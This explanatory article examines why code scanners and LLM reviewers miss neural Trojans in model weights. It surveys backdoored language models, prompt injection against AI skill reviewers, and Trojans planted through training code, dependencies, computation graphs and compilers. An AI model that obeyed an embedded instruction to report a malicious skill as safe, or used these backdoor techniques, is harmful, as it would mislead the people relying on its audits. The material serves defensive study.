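A language model can review code without a fixed list of patterns, so it might detect the missing check in TensorFlow even though no rule describes it. Tests from 2025 suggest that language models find more flaws than conventional scanners, but they also flag a lot of sound code.

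*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) compares three models (GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) with three scanners (SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code) on ten C# projects containing 63 flaws. None of the projects were machine learning code. The models averaged F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80, and the scanners 0.26 to 0.55. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of a tool's warnings that are right), and a perfect score is 1. Mistral Large averaged about 78% for both recall and precision. SonarQube and CodeQL missed more flaws, but they had the smallest share of false alarms among their warnings, so they wasted less of the reviewer's time.

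*Leveraging Large Language Models for Command Injection Vulnerability Analysis in Python* (2025) does test language models on machine learning code. Of its 190 cases from popular open-source projects, 105 came from PyTorch and 46 from TensorFlow. The rates below are calculated from the published counts, excluding two invalid cases for each model.

| Model | Code | Real flaws found | Safe cases flagged |
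|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All projects | 73 of 82 (89%) | 81 of 106 (76%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PyTorch and TensorFlow | 55 of 64 (86%) | 64 of 85 (75%) |
| GPT-4o | All projects | 66 of 82 (80%) | 63 of 106 (59%) |
| GPT-4o | PyTorch and TensorFlow | 51 of 64 (80%) | 54 of 85 (64%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All projects | 56 of 82 (68%) | 26 of 106 (25%) |

In TensorFlow, Claude found all 12 real flaws but also flagged 25 of the 33 safe cases, so a reviewer using it would still have to read most of the code. DeepSeek-R1 was more selective, but it missed almost a third of the flaws.

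Claude's 86% is not comparable with the C and C++ analysers' figure of about 1%, even though both come partly from PyTorch and TensorFlow, because the tasks were very different. The language models had to decide whether each selected case contained one particular type of flaw, while the analysers had to find dozens of types of flaw in whole files, most of them in another language. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) applies language models to bugs in deep learning frameworks, which is much closer to the analysers' task.

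Both 2025 tests also used models that are now old, and newer models may do better on the same cases.

### How much does the choice of model matter?

A 2026 test ran AI-Infra-Guard, a free security scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, with different language models and kept the rest of the tool the same. One part of the scanner checks the versions of running AI software against a list of known flaws and needs no language model. Another part reviews agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) a new ability. Skills consist mainly of text and code, so the test covers code review, not the detection of Trojans in weights.

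*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lists the files in the package and searches them for clues, such as a script that downloads a program and immediately runs it. The language model then reads the relevant files, compares the skill's behaviour with its stated purpose, and labels the skill normal, suspicious or malicious. The tool never runs the skill. Checking the purpose matters because a simple pattern would flag both a settings manager and a picture resizer for opening a file of passwords, though only the settings manager has good reason to open it.

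To test the tool, the lab and researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen built a collection of test cases called SkillTrustBench. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents* (2026), they started with 62,652 real skills, cleaned and balanced the sample, and added attacks to some of them, ending up with 5,520 cases. The public scores use only a tenth of these. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* lists 285 malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal skills, and counts the first two groups as risky.

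Yang and colleagues tried nine judging models. False positive rates ranged from 1.20% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.67% with GPT 5.5. Converting the percentages back into skills makes the results easier to judge:

| Judging model | Normal skills flagged, of 166 | False positive rate | Risky skills missed, of 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 1.20% | 14 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 5 | 3.01% | 15 |
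| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 6.63% | 1 |
| GPT 5.5 | 31 | 18.67% | 4 |

The lowest rate is based on only two skills, so the real figure could easily be 4% or close to zero. The gap between 2 and 31 is too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 missed fewer risky skills than GPT 5.5 and also raised fewer false alarms, so the gap isn't simply a result of catching more attacks.

The highest rate means that the tool flagged nearly one normal skill in five. Help Net Security's September 2026 article *AI-Infra-Guard* misreads this to mean that nearly one warning in five is a waste of time. GPT 5.5 produced 417 warnings in this test, and only 31 of them (7%) were wrong.

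In practice, though, the share of false warnings could be far higher than one in five. Seventy percent of the skills in the test were risky, presumably far more than a company would see in its own reviews. If only 10 skills in 1,000 were risky and the error rates stayed the same, the tool with GPT 5.5 would flag about 185 normal skills along with the 10 risky ones, so 95% of its warnings would be false. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would flag about 12 normal skills and usually catch nine or ten of the risky ones.

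The tool's developers, Yang and colleagues, call over-reporting the main failure of language models as auditors. In a related part of the tool, they devote much of each instruction to what the model should not report. For example, they tell it to discard or downgrade flaws that an attacker cannot trigger remotely, such as a command built from text that someone types on their own machine. This probably removes many false alarms for online services. But a team that used the same instruction on training scripts, which people often start by hand, could lose many of the command injection warnings that Bandit would give.

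The scores need independent confirmation, because Tencent developed both the tool and, with its university partners, the test. In a separate comparison that used DeepSeek v4 Flash throughout, Tencent Zhuque Lab reports that Cisco's Skill Scanner had a false positive rate of 24%, and that NVIDIA's SkillSpector raised fewer false alarms but missed the most risky skills. The lab also cites an analysis of 67,453 skills from the ClawHub marketplace, in which 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from only one of three scanning methods. A team that switches scanners may get a largely different list of flagged skills.

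*SkillSecurer* (2026) independently compares the Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent tools, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the language model in each. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided whether each warning matched the attack that the researchers had planted. People checked 64 of these decisions and disagreed with 12, of which 10 concerned AI-Infra-Guard. These disagreements suggest that it can be difficult to decide whether a warning is right, which is a reason to treat small differences between the tools with caution.

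Unlike ordinary scanners, AI reviewers are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A malicious skill might include an instruction for the language model to report that everything is safe. AI-Infra-Guard's developers now mark file contents as data and tell the model not to follow commands in them, but they told Help Net Security that this is "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee".

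## Why does a source code scanner miss a neural Trojan?

The analysers and AI reviewers tested so far were looking for flaws in code they could read. But replacing a program's clean weights with Trojaned ones doesn't change its source code. Following one scan from start to finish shows where the scanner leaves out the weights.

### One scan, step by step

This short web program runs the digit classifier. A user sends an image and a model name, and the program returns a digit. The `@` sign multiplies tables of numbers, and `phi` is the fixed function φ.

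```
1  def classify(request):
2      name = request.args["model"]
3      net = np.load("models/" + name, allow_pickle=True)
4      x = read_pixels(request.files["image"])
5      if x.size != 784:
6          return "wrong size"
7      hidden = phi(net["W1"] @ x)
8      scores = phi(net["W2"] @ hidden)
9      return str(scores.argmax())
```

Commercial products differ, and vendors do not publish every detail, but a thorough scanner goes through roughly five steps.

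First, the scanner parses the text by splitting each line into names and symbols and checking that they form valid Python. Line 7 has eleven such pieces, from `hidden` to the closing bracket.

Second, it arranges the pieces in a syntax tree, which records how they fit together. Line 7 becomes:

```
assign to hidden
└─ call phi
   └─ multiply (@)
      ├─ look up "W1" in net
      └─ x
```

*W*₁ contains 235,200 numbers, but the tree has only the label "W1" and an instruction to look it up. The program loads these numbers when line 3 runs, and a source code scanner does not run that line.

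Third, the scanner builds a control flow graph, a map of the orders in which statements can run. This program has two routes: it stops at line 6 if the image has the wrong number of pixels, and otherwise goes on to lines 7, 8 and 9. A programmer who wanted to treat one pattern of pixels specially could add another `if`, which would add a third route to the graph. A Trojaned network doesn't need an extra route, because images with the trigger pass through lines 7 to 9 like any others.

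Fourth, the scanner traces untrusted data. Everything in `request` comes from an unknown user, so the scanner marks it as untrusted and follows it through the program. The model's name goes from line 2 into the file path on line 3. The image goes from line 4 through `x`, `hidden` and `scores` to the answer on line 9.

Fifth, the scanner checks what it has found against its rules. A scanner with suitable rules would report two serious problems in line 3, which lets a user choose the file and sets `allow_pickle=True`. It would not report the path from the image to the answer, because a classifier's answer is supposed to depend on the image.

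Suppose the programmer fixes both problems by replacing lines 2 and 3 with `net = np.load("digits.npz", allow_pickle=False)`. The scanner then reports no problems, even if `digits.npz` contains a Trojaned network.

A stricter rule could treat the weights file as untrusted and warn that the answer on line 9 depends on outside data. The warning would be accurate, and some reviewers might want it. But the scanner would give the same warning for every program that loads its weights from a file, so it would not help anyone tell a Trojaned model from a clean one.

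In some programs, nearly all of the behaviour is determined outside the source code. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes how Google cut the code of its translation service from 500,000 lines to 500 by switching to neural networks, and got more accurate translations. Nobody could learn from those 500 lines how the service translates a particular sentence. A scanner can also read the code of TensorFlow, the library they rely on, which had about 2.5 million lines, but that code is the same whichever model it runs.

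### A Trojan in one stored number

A model much smaller than the digit classifier makes it possible to check everything by hand. Suppose a lender scores each applicant with

*s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 + *v* × max(0, *t* − 0.9)

and approves the loan when *s* is above 0. Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are ordinary facts about the applicant, *t* is a third field on the form that is nearly always 0, and *v* is a weight that the program reads from a file:

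```
v = float(open("model.txt").read())
s = x1 + x2 - 1 + v * max(0, t - 0.9)
approved = s > 0
```

In the clean model, the file contains 0. In the Trojaned model, it contains 50.

For an applicant with *x*₁ = 0.2 and *x*₂ = 0.3, the first part of the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.5. If *t* is 0, then max(0, −0.9) is 0, so *v* has no effect and both models refuse the loan. If *t* is 1, then max(0, 0.1) is 0.1, and the Trojaned model adds 50 × 0.1 = 5.

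| *t* | *s*, clean model | *s*, Trojaned model | Trojaned model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Refuse |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Refuse |
| 0.95 | −0.5 | 2.0 | Approve |
| 1 | −0.5 | 4.5 | Approve |

The two models agree on every possible applicant as long as *t* is 0.9 or less. Their source code is identical, so all five steps of the scan give identical results. The only difference is one number in `model.txt`, which the scanner does not open.

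An attentive reviewer might still ask why the formula treats values of *t* above 0.9 differently, because both *t* and 0.9 appear in the toy's code. In a neural network, φ commonly replaces negative numbers with 0, as max(0, …) does in the toy, and the 0.9 would be one more number in the file. The program would contain only the general instruction to apply φ to all units at once, as on lines 7 and 8 of the web program.

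If the attacker had written `if t > 0.9: approved = True` instead, reviewers would have had a line to find, though they could still have missed it. Lohn describes a secret password that attackers added to the code of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment. The password went unnoticed for two years because it resembled ordinary debugging code, but a careful reader could have found it at any time. Reviewers can't tell whether the lender's file contains 0 or 50 by reading the three lines of code, however carefully they read.

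### Why not read the numbers as well?

The lender could open `model.txt` and see whether it contains a Trojan. This doesn't work for a real neural network, and size is only one reason.

A weight means little by itself, because many different sets of numbers produce the same behaviour. The suspicious term in the toy, 50 × max(0, *t* − 0.9), equals 5 × max(0, 10*t* − 9). It also equals the sum of fifty units that each contribute 1 × max(0, *t* − 0.9), in which case no 50 appears. Shuffling the digit classifier's 300 intermediate units along with their weights also leaves its answers unchanged, and there are about 3 × 10^614 possible orders. A reviewer therefore cannot find Trojans by searching other files for the numbers in a known one.

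Training also doesn't necessarily confine a Trojan to one part of the network. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) describes a test on toy language models trained to produce negative text when they read a trigger word. The researchers replaced one block of the network at a time with its average output. Replacing any one of the main processing blocks (called MLPs) stopped the trigger from working, so the behaviour depended on all of them. This could partly be because small models tolerate little damage of any kind. But when the researchers kept the MLPs fixed during the attack, the model still learned a weak version of the Trojan elsewhere, although training took 50% longer. A reviewer who checked only the MLPs would have missed that version.

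Larger models show a similar build-up over several layers. TrojAI was a research programme on neural Trojans run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 40 language models in which simple classifiers tried to tell whether a Trojan was active from the activity after each layer. When the clean examples contained a decoy word, the classifiers did no better than chance at the input, then improved over the next few layers and levelled off after about the fourth of 32. The researchers knew the triggers and could supply examples of them, which a reviewer with an unfamiliar model cannot do.

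The TrojAI researchers also tried to isolate a Trojan as a recognisable feature inside a network. They used two question-answering models, a clean one and a Trojaned one that answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text it was given. For each of the 12 layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the layer's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the 16,384 features per layer seemed to have clear meanings, such as quantity or music. If one of them represented the Trojan, the word "playfully" should have changed the active features more in the Trojaned model than in the clean one. In several layers it did, but the harmless control word "talkative" had a similar effect, so Reese and colleagues could not conclude that they had found the Trojan. They stress that the method might work with better training,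 and two models are a small sample. Still, a code reviewer has much less to work with than these specialists, who knew the trigger and had a clean model for comparison.

A Trojan can be spread over many weights without changing most of the network. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker may need to alter only a handful of neurons among millions. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes an altered version of Phi-2, a Microsoft language model with 2.78 billion weights. It differed from the original in about 0.0002% of those weights, or roughly 5,600, all in two of the model's tables. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's top choice for the next word (or part of a word) matched the original's at every position Tanveer checked.

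With a trusted copy of the original, a computer could find those 5,600 changes by subtraction. Without one, the reviewer has 2.78 billion plausible numbers and no indication of which were changed. Another clean version of the model is a poor substitute, because ordinary training also changes many weights. Tanveer trained two copies of GPT-2, an older language model, on the same text with the same settings but different random starting states. The average difference between their predictions, on a standard measure for comparing probabilities, was about 3,770 times the difference between the clean and Trojaned Phi-2. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two comparisons involve different models, but it suggests that harmless differences can easily be larger than malicious ones.

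Statistical analysis of a model's weights can sometimes detect a Trojan that can't be found by reading. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) found in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* that the last layer of a Trojaned image classifier often has an unusual distribution of weights for the label the attacker chose. A source code scanner can't detect this pattern because it never reads the weights.

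### Why the true and false positive rates are equal

The examples so far concern particular programs, but the same reasoning applies to any tool that reads only code.

Let *c* stand for the code of a program. The scanner flags that program with some probability P(flag | *c*), which for most scanners is either 0 or 1. Its true positive rate, the share of Trojaned models it flags, is an average over all the programs that come with Trojaned weights:

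true positive rate = Σ P(flag | *c*) × P(*c* | Trojaned)

Its false positive rate is the same average over programs that come with clean weights:

false positive rate = Σ P(flag | *c*) × P(*c* | clean)

The sign Σ means adding up the terms for every possible program. If the code is independent of whether the weights are Trojaned, each program is equally common among Trojaned and clean cases, so P(*c* | Trojaned) = P(*c* | clean). The two sums therefore have equal terms, and the two rates are the same.

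Suppose a company has 1,000 programs, 100 of them with Trojaned weights, and its scanner flags 30% of all programs. If the flags are unrelated to whether the weights are Trojaned, the scanner should flag about 30 of the 100 Trojaned programs and 270 of the 900 clean ones. About one in ten programs would be Trojaned in both the flagged group and the group that passed, so the company would do as well by picking 300 programs at random. A scanner that flagged nothing or everything would be no better, because it would still flag Trojaned and clean programs at the same rate, 0% or 100%.

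More capable tools have the same limitation. The formula doesn't depend on how the scanner reaches its verdict, so it also applies to a team of human reviewers, a language model or the combined results of five products, as long as they see only the code. An AI reviewer that found every ordinary flaw in PyTorch would still flag models with Trojans in their weights at the same rate as clean ones.

All of this depends on the independence assumption, which is often reasonable. In the BadNets scenario, for example, the customer sets the layout first, so the Trojan is unlikely to have influenced it. But the assumption can fail in at least three ways.

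An attacker can plant a Trojan by changing code, such as the training script or the network's layout. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) surveys this type of attack.

The code may also name the model it downloads. A scanner with a list of known Trojaned models could flag any program that downloads one, but only after someone else had detected the Trojan.

The last exception involves habits, since teams that download models carelessly may also write careless code and end up with more Trojaned models. Suppose a scanner flags unsafe downloads in 50% of the programs with Trojaned weights but only 30% of those with clean weights. Its true positive rate for Trojans would then be higher than its false positive rate, and a manager could reasonably inspect the flagged programs first. But because the warnings would be about the downloads, a team could fix every problem the scanner flagged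 and still have a Trojan in its model.

A program can run with clean weights or Trojaned ones without any change to its code. A scanner that reads only the code therefore receives the same input in both cases and has no basis for giving different answers.

### Malware signatures and code coverage

Malware scanners check files for signatures, which are byte patterns or whole-file fingerprints that analysts have taken from known malicious programs. This works when attackers reuse the same instructions. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first defence against tampered code, but treats a Trojan in the weights as a separate threat. Microsoft has an interest in this distinction because the article promotes its own Trojan detector, but the distinction follows from how networks work.

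In the lender's model, the malicious content is the number 50. A signature for it would also match every file that contains a 50. A longer signature of, say, a few thousand weights would avoid these false alarms but would probably match only copies of one network. The 90 Trojaned digit networks in BadNets came from separate training runs, and even two runs with the same trigger can end with different weights.

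A scanner can still use a fingerprint to block exact copies of a file that analysts have confirmed contains a Trojan, but changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint. Publishers also use fingerprints to let customers confirm that a download matches the original. As Tanveer points out, a matching fingerprint, like a fixed commit, does not rule out a Trojan that was already in the file.

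Scanners on model-sharing sites can overlook hidden behaviour even when it is written as text. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a model that passed all of Hugging Face's security scans despite having malicious instructions in its chat template, the text that formats a conversation for the model.

Code coverage fails for a different reason. It measures how much of a program the tests have run, usually as a percentage of lines or branches. High coverage is a good sign in ordinary software, where a line that no test has reached may hide a bug or a backdoor. For example, if every test applicant had *t* = 0, a branch coverage report would show that no test had taken the true branch of the earlier `if t > 0.9` line, and a reviewer might look into it.

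The version with *v* has no such branch. One test applicant with *t* = 0 runs all three lines, so coverage is 100% for both the clean and the Trojaned model. The web program needs two test images, one of the right size and one of the wrong size, to cover every line and both routes. Adding a thousand images with the trigger would not raise its coverage.

A finer measure, activation coverage, could record which units become active during testing. In the toy, this would help because it would show that max(0, *t* − 0.9) had never risen above 0. It is less helpful when the units that respond to a trigger also respond to ordinary inputs. A tester could then see every unit switch on and off without trying the combination that sets off the Trojan. If each of the digit classifier's 300 intermediate units can be on or off, there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Tanveer suggested activation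 coverage as a possible guide for searching a model for weaknesses, but did not use it in the reported searches.

### Has anybody tested this on commercial scanners?

No published experiment appears to have compared the results of commercial source code scanners on programs with clean weights and programs with Trojaned weights. The claim that these scanners miss neural Trojans therefore rests on the argument above, not on a measured detection rate.

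*Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article by the security company TrendAI, calls Trojaned models "nearly invisible" to static analysis and code review. It describes no test of this and recommends TrendAI's own platform, which it says detects tampered models. The conclusion about code review is probably right, but the article is not independent evidence for it. The article also supports its warning with a count by JFrog, another security company, of 400 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. That count does not show how many models have Trojans in their weights, or whether a scanner would miss them.

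Published tests of model scanners also concern malicious code. *Beyond F1* (2026) evaluates tools such as ModelScan and Fickling. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), ModelScan detected 29% of 41 malicious models and PickleScan detected 56%. The researchers had found all 41 with their own tool, so the comparison favours that tool. A low score in these tests means that a scanner missed instructions in the file. Better lists of dangerous functions could raise the score, but they would not help a scanner find a Trojan in a file that contains only numbers.

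TrojAI came closer to the right experiment, since its organisers tested detectors on a mix of clean and Trojaned models and kept the test models secret. But the programme's goal was to detect Trojans in finished models, and the two main approaches that emerged were analysing the weights and searching for the trigger. Reese and colleagues also report that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in real attacks, so anyone testing a code scanner would have to use Trojaned models made by researchers.

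Such a test would take little effort. A tester could scan each of 100 programs twice, once with a clean weights file and once with a Trojaned file of the same name and format. Every program would appear once in each group, so the code would be independent of the Trojan. If the argument is right, the two reports for each program will be identical. Perhaps nobody has published this test because the result seems too obvious.

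Testing a particular product would still be worthwhile, because many vendors sell source code analysis in a package with malware scanning and other tools, and a buyer may not know which files each part opens. The buyer could scan a program twice, changing only the weights file. If the two reports differed, some part of the package must have examined that file, and the buyer could ask the vendor which part it was and what it had found.

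## When does a neural Trojan leave traces in code?

Some attackers plant a neural Trojan by changing something a reviewer can read, such as the training script, a library the project depends on, the saved computation graph, or the compiler that turns a finished model into machine code. If the code stays the same, a source code scanner misses the Trojan.

| What the attacker changes | Where the hidden behaviour usually ends up | What the reviewer would have to read |
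|---|---|---|
| Training code | The weights | The training script |
| A library | The running program; the weights file stays clean | The source of every package the program loads |
| The computation graph | The saved graph; the weights stay clean | The model file, in a graph viewer |
| The compiler | The compiled program; the graph and weights stay clean | The compiler's source, or the machine code |

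### Training code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied an attacker who changes only the calculation of *E*, the error that training reduces. This attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The altered code adds a second error to the ordinary one:

*E* = *a* × (error on the normal task) + *b* × (error on the hidden task)

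The rest of the script then does its usual job of reducing *E*, so the network learns both tasks.

In one experiment, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs was 65.3% accurate on ordinary images with or without the Trojan. The Trojaned version labelled 99% of images containing the trigger as "hen", the label the attacker had chosen. Another network counted the faces in a photograph. Its Trojaned version still counted correctly about 87% of the time, but when a single pixel was turned off, it instead identified four particular people with 62% accuracy.

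A reviewer can see this kind of change, because it consists of extra lines in the script. Recognising it as an attack is harder, since honest training code often adds several errors together too. A programmer who wants the digit classifier to cope with slightly shifted images might write:

`loss = error(net(x), y) + 0.5 * error(net(shift(x)), y)`

*E* is usually called the loss. A sabotaged line could look much like a legitimate one and differ only in what its functions do to the images and labels. A scanner would parse either line into a tree of function calls, a multiplication and an addition. Neither line opens a file, runs a system command or contains a password, so no security rule applies. The sabotaged line is valid Python, and to recognise that it trains the network to do the wrong thing, a reviewer must know what the network is supposed to learn.

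Automated tests did not help much either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three of the most popular PyTorch projects checked only the shape of the loss, such as whether it was a single number, and not its value. Checking the value is difficult because it varies with the hardware and with random choices during training. The attack also slows training and uses more memory, but a team would notice only if it knew the normal figures for its own machines and settings. In 2020 the two researchers considered human review the only defence that open-source frameworks had against such malicious code.

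A better check has been proposed that uses the computation graph. PyTorch records the operations that lead to the loss so that it can calculate its gradient, ∇*E*. The hidden task requires at least one extra pass through the network, which adds operations to this record. An expert would inspect an honest graph once and sign it. The training program would then compare its own graph with the signed one at every step, because the attack can succeed even if it is active in only some of the steps.

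Their prototype shows the difference between the graphs for one Trojaned network, but they report no false alarm rate. Any legitimate change to the loss would presumably need a new signature, so the check would suit a stable training script better than research code that changes every day. The check also assumes that the attacker can't alter the signed graph or the code that updates the weights. A company that downloads a finished model can't use it unless the supplier also provides the training code.

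### A library the project depends on

A Python program shares its memory with every package it imports, directly or indirectly. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz point out in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* that any of these packages can therefore replace a function or value that belongs to another. They demonstrate this harmlessly with a package that changes PyTorch's value of π to 3.0. Any program that uses this package then gets 3.0 from PyTorch, whichever it imports first.

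An attacker could replace the function that runs a model with one that gives a chosen answer when it detects a trigger. The weights file would be unchanged, so even a perfect examination of the weights would not find the Trojan.

The change appears as an assignment in a package that may be several dependencies removed from the project, and the reviewer may have many packages to search. Hugging Face's transformers library has 305 direct and indirect dependencies, compared with 14 for requests, a widely used package for fetching web pages. Bandit or Semgrep can scan the packages' Python source if the reviewer includes it, but some packages contain compiled parts whose source the publisher may not have released.

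Ordinary rules would still miss the attack. Tools that look for malicious packages mostly search for sensitive system calls and unexpected network traffic, and this attack needs neither. Reassigning an existing name is also one of the most common operations in Python.

Unlike the altered loss, this attack leaves a pattern that a rule could describe. Gao and colleagues suggest searching the source of every dependency for code that overwrites variables in other packages. Security engineers who also understand machine learning would then judge each case. The researchers believe packages rarely modify one another, in which case such a rule would raise few false alarms, but they do not report testing it. If an attacker has disguised the code, a reviewer would also need to run the package. A check inside the program would be unreliable because the malicious package could replace the check too.

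### Are open-source developers aware of the risk?

Gao and colleagues also measured how often machine learning developers discuss attacks through dependencies. They collected 549,635 issues and pull requests (reports of problems and proposed changes to the code) from the 50 most popular deep learning projects on GitHub in October 2024. They used the language model GPT-3.5 to select any that might concern a known safeguard against such attacks, then used GPT-4, a stronger model, to classify which safeguards each discussion covered.

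| Project | Issues and pull requests | Related to supply-chain security | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face transformers | 28,867 | 883 | 3.06% |
| TensorFlow | 60,711 | 1,108 | 1.83% |
| PyTorch | 119,366 | 1,668 | 1.40% |
| Keras | 18,293 | 160 | 0.87% |

A set of beginner lessons with only 279 issues and pull requests had the highest share, 14%. The big frameworks, which most other projects depend on, were mostly in the lower half of the list.

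The researchers repeated the analysis on 302,033 issues and pull requests from 50 popular Linux projects and found a similar spread. Machine learning developers therefore seem about as aware of these risks as other developers. Gao and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because machine learning packages tend to have more dependencies and models are vulnerable to additional kinds of attack.

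These modest shares probably overstate the interest in security. The most popular safeguard was version pinning, or requiring an exact version of a dependency. Of the 50 projects, 21 discussed it at least ten times, but usually because developers wanted reproducible results. Only two projects discussed a process for vetting dependencies that often, although vetting is the safeguard most likely to catch an overwritten function.

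TensorFlow's maintainers merged 80% of the security-related changes they closed, and PyTorch's merged 64%. The changes PyTorch's maintainers rejected included two proposals to remove optional dependencies to reduce the risk of an attack. A maintainer did not think removing one of these packages was worth the trouble.

The researchers checked the language models' work on 200 pull requests. The models had found 97.8% of the relevant ones, but about a fifth of those they flagged were irrelevant. A score of 97.8% requires at least 45 relevant cases, whereas 200 pull requests drawn from the whole collection would probably contain fewer than ten. The sample may therefore have come from a set the models had already filtered, in which case the models could have missed more than 2.2% of the relevant pull requests overall. Discussion is also only a rough sign of care, since a project could vet its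 dependencies thoroughly and rarely write about it.

### The computation graph

An attacker can edit the graph in the saved file without changing the program or the weights. HiddenLayer demonstrated its version of this attack, ShadowLogic, on a trained image classifier in the ONNX format by adding a branch that checks for bright red pixels. If the branch finds any, it overrides the network's answer with "tench", a kind of fish. The altered network gave 11 test photographs the same labels as the original, but labelled all 11 "tench" once they had a red square in the corner.

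A customer would notice an extra network added to a model only if they looked at the model's graph, which viewers such as Netron and Model Explorer can draw as a diagram of boxes and arrows. *BadNets* had dismissed such an addition as too obvious. The added branch is easy to spot in HiddenLayer's diagram, which colours it red and the original green, but a reviewer with an unfamiliar model has no such colours to go by. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch.

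A source code scanner doesn't open the saved model file. One that did would need new rules, and searching the file for malicious code wouldn't necessarily help, because the inserted branch consists only of standard comparisons, multiplications and additions. A later paper on language models, *ShadowLogic* (2025), calls such insertions "syntactically valid yet semantically malicious".

A Trojan built into a network's graph can survive retraining. The *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* survey describes an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of a network and retrained it on clean data. A Trojan in the graph still worked 96.2% of the time, while one stored in the weights, as in BadNets, worked less than 2% of the time. A company that plans to retrain a downloaded model therefore still has a reason to inspect its graph.

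The simplest check is to compare the saved graph with the design it is supposed to follow. The survey recommends keeping an accurate copy of that design. A program can then list extra layers, unexpected shortcuts from input to output, and operations that are not in the design. This is quick and catches obvious branches, but it often misses a Trojan whose parts are spread over many layers. It also helps little when someone downloads a model without a trustworthy description of its graph. *ShadowLogic* reports that the documentation for ONNX Runtime, a common program for running these files, includes no built-in way to verify or sign a graph, so users have to arrange the comparison themselves.

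Another approach is to prove that a graph cannot misbehave in one particular way. Servers often process several users' requests in one batch, and a malicious graph could copy one user's data into another's answer. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called the Batch Isolation Checker that looks for such leaks. It traces data through the graph's operations, much as a source code scanner traces untrusted input.

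The checker numbers the users and labels every value in the calculation with the lowest and highest numbers among the users whose data could have affected it. User 3's image starts with the labels (3, 3). Multiplying it by the weights, which belong to no user, leaves the labels unchanged. If an operation mixes in data from user 1, the labels become (1, 3), and later operations cannot undo this. If an answer's two labels differ, it depends on more than one user's data, so the checker reports a leak.

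Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of leaks and found leaks in 269. These leaks came from an operation that rescales numbers using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, and they appear unintentional. The checker did neither for the other 1,050 files. It needs a rule for every operation in the graph and fixed sizes for all its tables of numbers, and many files presumably did not meet these requirements. Each proof applies only to the input size that the researchers tested.

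Such a proof is much stronger than a clean report from a scanner that searches for known patterns, but it rules out only leaks between users. The classifier with the hidden tench branch should pass, because each user's answer still depends only on that user's photograph.

### Do commercial products find Trojans in the graph?

Protect AI, the company behind NB Defense, claims that its Guardian scanner detects architectural backdoors. The *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* survey cites a company report that Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 findings in 51,700 models. According to the report, Guardian's new detectors for ONNX and TensorFlow files had identified "additional architectural backdoors". The 352,000 findings appear to include every kind of problem that Guardian looks for, not only Trojans.

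The survey is inconsistent about how serious the graph findings are. One passage describes them as suspicious, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could activate the hidden branches. Another calls them the first confirmed examples outside the laboratory. The first description is more convincing, because an unusual branch may have an innocent purpose and Guardian's own label for one flagged file begins with "Suspicious".

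As with source code scanners, a count of findings doesn't measure accuracy. Measuring it would require graphs with known Trojans and clean graphs with unusual but legitimate branches. According to the 2025 survey, public test collections mostly contained Trojans planted through training data or weights, and TrojAI had not extensively tested Trojans in the graph, although a 2024 round included them. HiddenLayer, which also sells AI security products, demonstrates its attack but doesn't report how often any detector finds it.

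Guardian may well detect simple branches, since these are not hard to describe in a rule. Before relying on it for this, a buyer could ask for its true and false positive rates on graphs, and for at least one flagged model whose hidden behaviour someone has triggered.

### The compiler

Companies often compile a model before installing it on phones or other devices. The compiler translates the computation graph into machine code in several stages. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it added a trigger check and an alternative answer during this process. A reviewer could have correctly approved the training data, training code, graph and weights, because the Trojan did not exist until the model was compiled.

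The trigger activated the Trojan every time, and the Trojan never changed the answer for a clean input. A tester would have almost no chance of finding the trigger by accident, because the image trigger has 2^300 possible patterns and the much simpler text trigger never appeared in Wikipedia.

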